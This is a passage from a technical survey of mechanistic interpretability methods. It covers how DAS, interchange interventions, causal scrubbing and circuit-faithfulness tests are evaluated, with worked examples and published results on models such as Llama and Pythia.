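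Researchers using Boundless DAS still have to choose the layer and the token. Wu and colleagues trained it separately at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price onwards, with the token before that digit as a control where they expected to find nothing. Later work has only partly automated this choice. The carry study and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) both use Boundless DAS to avoid a manual search over sizes, but the carry study still screens a short list of places. MIB accepts a script that picks the token for each input, which helps when, for example, the correct option can appear anywhere in a question. The person who submits the map has to write this script, so it becomes part of the hypothesis.

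### Comparing fitted directions with neurons and features

MIB's single-variable track includes questions about cities, where the variables are the city's continent, country and language. Half the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets, so the answer should change to the source's. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. In the addition task, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark excludes prompts that the network gets wrong, so the scores cover only how the network produces correct answers.

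Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that fix the candidate directions in advance: neurons, *principal components* (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. These methods learn a mask to select the candidates that best fit the causal model. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives IIA in per cent at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

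| Method | Position of the answer | Continent | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 70 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 64 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 57 | 56 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 62 | 57 | 45 |

DAS has the highest score in every column, and autoencoder features do no better than neurons. The pattern is similar in most of the other tests. The carry in Gemma-2 2B is an exception, with DAS at 35% and the three selection methods at 43% to 44%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results for the carry to be at chance.

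DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method that fits its directions to the causal model. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper reference point for methods that find features without supervision. The comparison favours DAS for someone who already has a hypothesis and wants to edit one variable. It is less relevant to someone who uses autoencoder features to discover which variables exist, since DAS needs a variable to look for. It is also unclear from the table how much of the lead comes from better directions and how much from greater freedom to fit.

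A later competition on the same benchmark makes this harder to settle. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added nonlinear steps to DAS during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the best scores from 83% to 89% for continents and from 64% to 79% for countries, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65%. They caution that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network, a problem covered in the next section.

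### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model might answer by moving around that circle. The paper covers months, weekdays and hours, with ordinary addition for comparison.

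The causal model had three variables: the starting concept (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). Suppose the source question is six months after October and the base question is two months after April. Swapping in the source's starting month should give two months after October, which is December. Swapping in its offset should give six months after April, which is October. Swapping in its answer should give April.

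They first patched whole activations to find where to look. In the weekday task, the offset reached the last token at layer 15, and the answer appeared there around layer 18. They then ran DAS at the last token after every attention block and every MLP, with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. Each task had 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs, all from prompts that the model answers correctly. The table gives the test IIA in per cent at layer 18. They measured the first two variables just before the MLP and the answer just after it.

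| Task | Starting concept | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP at layer 18, IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs into a result. The lower scores for the inputs to addition may mean that the model has already mixed the two numbers by then.

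The test pairs were new, but most of their prompts had already been used to fit the map. The weekday task has only 98 prompts, of which the model gets about 70 right, so thousands of random pairs must reuse the same prompts. Feucht and colleagues also chose the number of dimensions by its score on the test pairs. With 512 pairs, this probably raises the score by no more than a point or two. Because the prompts repeat, the scores are weak evidence of how well the map works on new wordings.

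Swaps between tasks give better evidence, because the directions were not trained on them. Feucht and colleagues combined the "answer" subspaces of two tasks and copied the activations inside them from one task to the other. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8. If it had reached February by moving around a circle of months, the copy should have carried over February, or perhaps the number 2. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100 (such as 114), more than 60% of the time, and it never named a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made it answer February about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

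The subspace DAS fitted to the answer therefore seems to contain a sum, which later layers turn into a month. Swaps between month prompts couldn't show this, because copying either 14 or February leads to the same output. To get February from an addition prompt's activations, one should therefore look for a sum of 14 rather than 2, the month's number.

Feucht and colleagues also used the subspaces to find 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose output vectors lie largely inside the subspace for the result of addition. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%.

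The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The swaps between tasks fit only if Monday counts as 5, a shift that Feucht and colleagues introduced after seeing the results and can't fully explain. In another experiment, they set the sum directly by changing features that repeat at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. This worked in all the tasks, but only with the features at ten times their usual strength.

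These periodic features may also explain MIB's poor results for the carry in the same model. If Llama represents the sum through its remainders after division by numbers such as 10 and 100, it may have no separate variable for carrying the one. The low score would then accurately reflect an error in the causal model. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility, but also mention that the carry might exist in a nonlinear form that DAS can't find.

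### What the method takes from structure

DAS counts as a causal method because it evaluates an alignment by the effects of swaps. But experiments determine only which directions to use, and the researcher sets most of the rest of the map beforehand. The layer and the token come from the network's architecture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains that the method also assumes that variables occupy perpendicular subspaces whose sizes, plus an unused remainder, add up to the width of the layer. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers fix this division in advance and then treat a low loss as sufficient evidence for the algorithm.

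The perpendicular form can be wrong even in a linear network. Suppose a network stores V and W as amounts along two directions that are 60° apart. The base has V = 1 and W = 2, and the source has V = 3 and W = 6. Swapping the coordinate along V's direction should raise V by 2. But the cosine of 60° is 0.5, so that coordinate also includes half of W, and the swap raises V by 4, to 5 instead of 3. DAS may then report a mediocre score for V even though the network stores it along a single direction.

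The trained directions determine where to write a new value, but not which coordinates represent "March". As with other interchange interventions, those coordinates have to come from prompts that contain the month, and the swaps don't test values that didn't come from a prompt.

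## How flexible a fitted map may be

DAS searches only among rotations of a layer's activations, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in another form, such as whether two neurons have the same sign. Allowing more complicated maps would fix this, but a high IIA might then come from the map and not from the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an invertible map that gives a perfect IIA.

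### A map that works as a lookup table

The five assumptions are fairly mild. First, the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings of text can. Second, no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Third, at every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make it the network's single highest-scoring output. Fourth, the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare. Fifth, the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights.

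The first "and" network from earlier, which outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, illustrates the proof. We number its input pairs from 1 to 4 in the order (true, true), (true, false), (false, true), (false, false), and let the map give pair n the new coordinates (n, n), so that each coordinate identifies the whole pair. We then choose an algorithm that this network clearly doesn't run. Its variable V records whether the two inputs in a pair are equal, and it outputs "true" if V and x₁ are both true, which also computes "and". We align V with the first coordinate.

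Copying the first coordinate from input 4 into a run on input 2 gives (4, 2). In the algorithm, the same swap makes V true, because the source's inputs are equal. Since x₁ is true in the base, the algorithm outputs "true". No ordinary input has the coordinates (4, 2), so we can translate them back into any unused activations. If we pick h₁ = h₂ = 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the network also outputs "true". We assign the other 11 mixed pairs their own activations in the same way, and the network then matches the algorithm on every swap.

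The general proof does this layer by layer. Countable inputs give only countably many mixed combinations, while a continuous range of activations produces each answer, so unused activations are always available for another combination. The map identifies the base and the source, computes the algorithm's answer, and outputs activations that produce it. The network then only has to read the answer out. A rotation doesn't have this freedom, because it translates every combination back by the same fixed rule.

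### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation with a reversible network, a small neural network that can also run backwards. The task was to judge whether two pairs both match or both differ. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, but with the reversible network it was close to 100% in every layer. Where the network being studied appeared to hold the comparisons therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

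Another experiment used two networks whose algorithms were known. Both computed (A and B) or (B and C), where each letter stands for whether a pair matches. Interchange intervention training made one network compute the two "ands" first, and made the other compute "A or C" first and then combine it with B. With rotations of the second layer as the map, the algorithm that the network had learned scored about 100%, while the other scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the reversible network as the map, both algorithms scored almost 100% in both networks.

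The IOI experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proxy had a single variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. The map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the proxy with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than before their training. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task.

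The 410M model began to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps scored close to perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

### Replies to the theorem

The theorem proves that a map exists but does not show that it could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, training did not always find a working map. The score for an algorithm that copies the first item of the first pair stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible network was too small. In one of five separately trained copies of the 410M model, the map failed even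 though the model had learned IOI. A low score from a complex map is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

Testing on new names makes a bigger difference. The main IOI test used new sentences but allowed names from the training set. When fitting and testing used different names, the untrained 410M model could no longer be aligned. The trained model still gave a perfect score with the reversible network and a fairly high one with a linear map. The untrained model's earlier perfect score seems to have come from something like a table of names.

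A second reply defends the restriction to linear maps. The restriction reflects the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that concepts in a network correspond to directions or other linear subspaces. Much successful work relies on this hypothesis, and it is consistent with how the scores of linear maps followed the 410M model's accuracy. It is also consistent with months being arranged on a circle, since the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, store the sequence in a form that is not linear at all.

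Sutter et al. (2025) describe a *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss what a network stores, unrestricted maps fit every algorithm, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing a level of flexibility in between. They lean towards the linear hypothesis in the indirect object identification (IOI) case but say that they can't justify this formally.

Philosophers have met this problem before, in "triviality arguments" against the idea that a physical system runs a computation whenever some mapping matches their states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask which mappings to allow. One of their examples is a circuit with four input bits and two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two bits match. D₂ records whether the bits match in both pairs or differ in both. The output copies D₂, so D₁ affects nothing.

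We can define B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the last two bits match. Described with D₁ and B₂, the same circuit compares each pair of bits separately and then compares the results. If D₁ and B₂ are both 1 and we change D₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1, D₂ must also change to 0, which changes the output. The new description is exact, but the step that combines the two comparisons happens in the translation from D₁ and B₂ back to D₁ and D₂.

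Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. The test with new names supports this because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the score on familiar names had not done.

### A direction that works when its parts do not

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes the *subspace illusion*, in which a fitted direction changes the output through a part of activation space that the network doesn't normally use. The paper illustrates this with a network that has three hidden neurons. On input x, h₁ and h₃ equal x, and h₂ is always 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would affect it but never varies. The table shows swaps from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

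| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₁ swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If we plot h₁ horizontally and h₂ vertically, every ordinary input lies on the horizontal axis, but only vertical movement affects the output. The source has a larger h₁ than the base, so it lies further along the diagonal between the axes. Giving the base the source's position along the diagonal moves the base right and up, from (1, 0) to (3, 2). The output changes to 5, the same result as swapping h₃, the neuron that the network really uses.

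*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also proposes checks for this illusion. One removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeats the swap with what is left. Here that leaves h₂, and swapping it does nothing, which reveals the illusion. A similar effect to the original swap would have been evidence against an illusion. Another check compares how much the two parts vary across ordinary inputs. In this network, h₁ varies and h₂ does not.

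Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, and Atticus Geiger was an author of both the reply and the paper it answered. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argues that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. Sutter and colleagues also attribute the second point to Jørgensen and colleagues, in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). Wu and colleagues also see nothing inherently wrong with an intervention using directions that don't affect the output.

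This last point seems right. Suppose changing a variable normally shifts two neurons by (3, 1), and only the second neuron affects the output. The direction of that shift lies mostly along the first neuron, but swapping along it still reproduces exactly what the network does. Removing the first neuron's part leaves the result unchanged, so the direction would pass the first check. An effect is suspicious if it appears only when the two parts are combined.

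### When a part does more than the whole

The table contains a simpler warning sign: copying both h₁ and h₂ does nothing, but copying one direction in their plane moves the output by 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this comparison in general. If the output responds linearly, let Δ be the difference between the source's activations and the base's, and w the output's weights on them. Then

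effect of copying everything = w · Δ

effect of copying along direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The largest effect any single direction can have is

½ (|w||Δ| + w · Δ)

In the table, Δ is (4, 0) and w is (0, 2) for the first two neurons. They are perpendicular, so the whole of Δ has no effect. The best direction is a diagonal, with an effect of ½ · 2 · 4 = 4, and the other diagonal has an effect of −4. If w and Δ were 60° apart instead, the best direction would have 1.5 times the effect of the whole of Δ.

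The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training tends to select directions near this maximum. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the whole state. In one experiment on movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz fitted a direction at the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and this direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing only the loss, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, kept DAS close to that effect across fourteen models. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective. An excess makes a direction unreliable for predicting the size of an edit's effect, but it doesn't make the direction wrong.

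### Joining two unrelated directions

In the subspace illusion, the direction that changes the output is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which that direction is active. Suppose a language model correctly matches verbs to subjects, and we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. The neuron's value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another direction has the value −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural subjects, and its sign determines whether the model uses "is" or "are".

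DAS could now appear to confirm an absurd rule, that the subject's gender determines the verb's number. Swapping from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal between the two directions raises both values by 1. The gender neuron goes to 0, and the number direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". A plural subject would also have given +0.5, so that value is not unusual in itself.

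They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. Parasite features can arise in real models without the extra neuron, because these models often have a direction that separates inputs by something they don't use for the task. In experiments on pretrained models, DAS found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore rules out the lookup table, but it still allows some false matches.

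### Edits that leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even a swap between two ordinary activations can produce one outside the natural range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes has some pair of points for which this happens.

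Leaving the range is harmless if later layers don't respond to the difference, but it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, which is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes, A and B, in which a positive score means A. A common way to make a network classify a B input as A is to add the average difference between the classes to the input's activations. For one of the two B inputs, this raised the score through a neuron that A inputs also use. For the other, the whole score came from a neuron that is inactive on every ordinary input. Both edits changed the classification to A, but only the first did so through the normal pathway. In an extended version of the network, the second edit could also produce a third class, C, when other parts of the input changed.

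In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that were silent on all the test prompts in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes at changing "he" to "she" or back depended on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. An optimiser will use such a pathway if one is available, but planting pathways can't show how common they are in ordinary models.

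On the pronoun task, distance from ordinary activations was a poor sign of a bad edit, because successes that used a planted pathway usually lay closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen used a better test. They reran each edit with every later MLP neuron held within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared.

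By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in the unmodified models relied on unusual neuron activity. The exception was DAS when it was barred from the main directions it would normally use, where about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspect. These figures are reassuring about standard methods, but the test flagged at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on a planted pathway in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

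A penalty during fitting can also discourage such edits. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that depended on the more visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues instead penalised the distance between the edited activation and the average of ordinary activations that have the intended variable values. In the price task that Boundless DAS had solved in Alpaca, a small penalty brought activations closer to their natural range without lowering IIA. They point out that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

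An edit that works through a hidden pathway may be enough if the goal is only to change the answer reliably on prompts like those tested. It is not enough to show how the network normally reaches the answer, or what the same edit will do on other inputs.

### Limiting and checking the map

The simplest safeguard is to fix the class of maps before seeing any scores and to explain the choice. Otherwise, researchers can keep adding layers to the map until the score is satisfactory. The strictest choice is the identity map, as in Asiaee's causal mechanism reduction. With a linear class, the conclusion is that if the network stores the variable linearly, it does so at the location the map identifies.

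Fitting the map to an untrained copy of the network, with the same data and as much training for the map, shows how much of the score can come from the map alone. Linear maps need this control too, as the earlier DAS results on large random networks showed. But an untrained network may have no direction that controls the verb, so the control can miss a parasite feature that exists only after training. A second useful control is to fit a false algorithm to the trained network, such as the rule that gender determines the verb's number. If the false algorithm also scores well, a high score for the proposed algorithm is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

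If more than one class of maps is plausible, the report should give the accuracy at each level of complexity for both the trained and the untrained network. For the 410M Pythia model, the eight-layer map scores almost the same on both, so its score is no evidence about what training produced. The linear scores differ widely between the two networks. Researchers who train probes, small models that predict a variable from a network's activations, have long argued about how to trade accuracy against complexity without agreeing on a rule, which is a good reason to publish the results for every level.

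Test inputs should contain values that the fitting data lacked, such as new names, and not just new sentences. Such inputs expose a lookup table but probably not a parasite feature, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" is likely to separate "king" from "queen" as well.

Copying the whole state can help there. If we copy everything from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the verb stays "is", so a fitted direction that changes it to "are" has an effect that copying the whole state does not. The comparison is fair only when base and source differ only in the variable in question. In MIB's multiple-choice task, for example, copying the whole vector can carry over the answer's letter along with its position, so a good direction for the position should do better than copying the whole vector.

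## Testing a finished map

Every map implies two predictions. Editing a component that the map covers should change the full network in the same way that the corresponding edit changes the proxy. Editing a component that the map leaves out should not change anything the proxy describes. Testing each prediction with both ordinary and extreme values gives four tests.

### Four tests on a very small network

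A 2026 series of posts that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* ran these tests on a network trained to compute XOR. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and every neuron applies the tanh function. The researchers could list every possible circuit, or choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four input pairs. Two of them, numbered 34 and 44, remained too similar to tell apart even with noisy inputs or inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1).

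The researchers then edited neurons and compared each circuit with the full network.

| Edited neuron | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | 34 follows the network slightly more closely than 44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Little effect, so both circuits pass | The output changes, so every circuit fails |

Extreme edits inside the circuit probably revealed nothing because tanh levels off. It gives 0.995 for an input of 3 and almost exactly 1 for 10 or 100. After a large edit, the later neurons therefore take nearly the same values in the circuit and in the network, whatever their other inputs are.

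All the circuits failed under extreme edits outside the circuit. The researchers took this as a sign that the boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network is not clean. That is true, but almost any neuron connected to the output will change it if pushed far enough, so the failure doesn't help to choose between circuits. It is more useful to increase the edit in steps and record where the proxy's prediction becomes wrong, which shows the range in which the map can be used. The researchers also averaged the four results, which put 34 ahead, but only the ordinary edits inside the circuit contributed much to that lead.

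The same four tests work for other proxies. For a fitted alignment, the outside is the leftover components and the directions perpendicular to the fitted ones. For a transcoder, the outside includes everything in the error terms, and the perturbation tests described earlier cover part of the inside. For a bridged model, the outside includes every direction in the dense model that the decoder never writes to.

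### Completeness and independence

A different comparison clearly separated the two circuits. It treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. As with single components, patching the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the circuit is *sufficient*, and patching its corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is *necessary*. The circuit is *complete* if patching the environment's clean activations into the corrupted run does not restore the clean output. It is *independent* if patching the environment's corrupted activations into the clean run does not change the output.

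Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they are different tests because patching holds only the patched side fixed, and the other side can still respond. Suppose a neuron e copies the input, a neuron p copies e, and the output is p. The clean input is 1, the corrupted input is 0, and the proposed circuit contains p but not e.

| Test | Patch | Output | Result |
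|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean p into the corrupted run | 1 | Pass |
| Necessity | Corrupted p into the clean run | 0 | Pass |
| Completeness | Clean e into the corrupted run | 1 | Fail |
| Independence | Corrupted e into the clean run | 0 | Fail |

Only the tests that patch the environment reveal that the circuit lacks the first step of the chain. In the XOR network, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only 34 had the highest score for both completeness and independence.

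The comparison could not show which connections belong to the circuit. Circuit 34 has several variants with the same neurons but different connections, and all got the same four scores. This is expected if the patches replace the activations of whole neurons, because the experiments are then identical for every variant. Telling the variants apart requires patching single connections or examining the weights.

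### Causal scrubbing

Patching a whole circuit shows which parts matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a full hypothesis about the computation. It replaces one activation with another wherever the hypothesis implies that the two are interchangeable.

The hypothesis consists of the network drawn as a graph, a simpler graph, and a list of which nodes correspond. In one example, the network takes three numbers as input, and its parts A, B and C feed into a part D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. C and the third number should not matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output.

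1. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so D should be true. Pick at random another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, pick any input whose second number is not, such as (9, 3, 5).
3. For C, pick any input at all.
4. When computing A, keep the 6 but take the other two numbers from a random input. When computing B, do the same with the 3.
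5. Compute D from these activations, and measure the loss against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this for many starting inputs gives the scrubbed loss. The usual score is

recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

where the shuffled loss is the network's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among inputs. If all the replacements really are interchangeable, the score is 100%.

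Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. The broad claim was that three heads check properties of the string, such as whether it has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and pass the results to the output. Two narrower claims described how the heads compute these checks. Adding one to the broad claim gave a score of 88%, adding the other gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The score falls because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35%. Revising the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with a few other changes, raised this to 86%.

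The procedure does not use a rule for translating values. It would give the same result if A were active for numbers up to 3 instead of numbers above 3, because the same inputs count as equal either way. A high score, like a high IIA, therefore supports copying activations between inputs but not setting a variable to a chosen value.

A false hypothesis can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a network that should add up a list but always adds 2 too much. The last entry of each list is 1 or −1, with equal chances, and the hypothesis is that this entry doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces it with the last entry of another list. In a quarter of cases, a 1 becomes −1 and the error falls from 2 to 0. In another quarter, a −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error stays at 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Checking the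 loss on individual inputs reveals the problem. Comparing the scrubbed output with the network's own output instead of the right answer also reveals it, because the two outputs differ by 2 in half of all cases.

Researchers disagree about how much a low score should count against a hypothesis. Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argues that if a network has the structure in the hypothesis, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could fail the test. One of the method's inventors later wrote that it mainly produced negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. For an intervention map, a low score refutes the hypothesis as stated, but a hypothesis with some wrong details may still predict the effects of the planned edits. Scrubbing one variable at a time shows which parts of the hypothesis are safe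 to use.

### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

Errors can also cancel between components. Suppose the kept heads in an IOI circuit contribute 2 to the logit difference, one discarded head adds 3, and another subtracts 3. The full network's logit difference is 2, and ablating both discarded heads leaves it at 2, so the circuit looks perfect. Ablating only the head that adds 3 gives −1, and the network predicts the wrong name.

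The commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* who warned of such cancellation proposed ablating only some of the discarded components at a time. If random subsets ablate each of the two heads half the time, the results are 2, 2, −1 and 5 equally often. These still average 2, so the evaluator has to look at the spread or use a loss that penalises errors in both directions. Random subsets may also miss a failure that requires a particular combination of many components.

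An adversary searches for such combinations. It assigns each discarded component a number that determines whether to ablate it, then adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent to maximise the loss. An adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by combining bits of noise that happen to raise the loss on one input. The commenter's team prevents this by making the adversary ablate the same components for a whole batch of inputs. The commenter also expects this to remove the need to freeze the normalisation factors during pruning.

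Wang and colleagues had used a related idea for components inside the circuit. According to *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, they called a circuit complete if it stays similar to the full network when one removes the same subset K of its components from both. In formula form,

|F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

should be small for every K, where F measures performance on the task, C is the circuit and N the full network. This is a stricter requirement than the completeness defined above, since it tests many partial edits and compares their effects in the two models. There are too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues used random ones, groups of heads with the same function, and a greedy search for the subset with the largest difference.

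An adversary could test a fitted alignment in the same way, by searching the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged for one that changes it. Finding no such swap doesn't prove that none exists, but it is better evidence for the alignment than a good average over edits that are easy to pass.

### Comparing the steps inside the network

A proxy can pass tests on the final output even though its intermediate steps are wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore compare the steps directly. They divide the network and the proxy into matching sequences of steps, with an encoder that turns activations into proxy values and a decoder that does the reverse. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions, each on all but a small share ε of inputs:

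- After running both models up to any step, the encoded network state equals the proxy's state.
- Starting from the encoded network state before a step, the proxy's version of that step gives the encoded state after it.
- Running the proxy up to any step, decoding its state and letting the network finish gives the network's usual answer.
- Replacing a single step of the network with the proxy's version leaves the answer unchanged.

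The whole chain needs testing as well as the single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the chain could be wrong on up to 50% of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that judges whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula with ten clauses. Their proxy reads the clauses and then tests assignments, using 34 neurons that respond to different sets of assignments. They described these neurons in two ways, with simple rules and with more complicated decision trees.

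| Error at the 34 neurons | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and network disagree about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Inserting the proxy's values changes the final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence. An evaluator who looked only at the answer would have chosen the simple rules, which describe the neurons less accurately.

The result also depends on which values the decoder writes. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but their decoder set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, inserting the proxy's values changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas with the simple rules and 24.9% with the trees. The low error rates in the table's last row therefore apply to edits with amplified values.

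The result also depends on which states count as equal. Another explanation, for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, matched perfectly when states with the same effect on later steps counted as equal, but never matched when Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded one intermediate result to one decimal place.

All four conditions use proxy values computed from the same input the network is run on. They don't test what happens when a variable takes a value from another input, so they complement interchange interventions but can't replace them.

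### Why one circuit can have several scores

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders traced the sensitivity of faithfulness scores to particular choices in how a circuit is tested. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the full network's logit difference. They had ablated the heads outside the circuit, but not the connections between its heads that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating every connection outside the circuit gave close to 150%.

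Ablating whole components and ablating individual connections test different proxies. As *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) explains, the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, so keeping a head also keeps many connections that the circuit may not include. If the proxy is a list of connections, the test should ablate individual connections.

The averaging method can also change the score. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the individual prompts are 300% and 50%, which average 175%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong on both prompts. On the real IOI circuit, scores for single prompts varied enormously, and some exceeded 10,000%.

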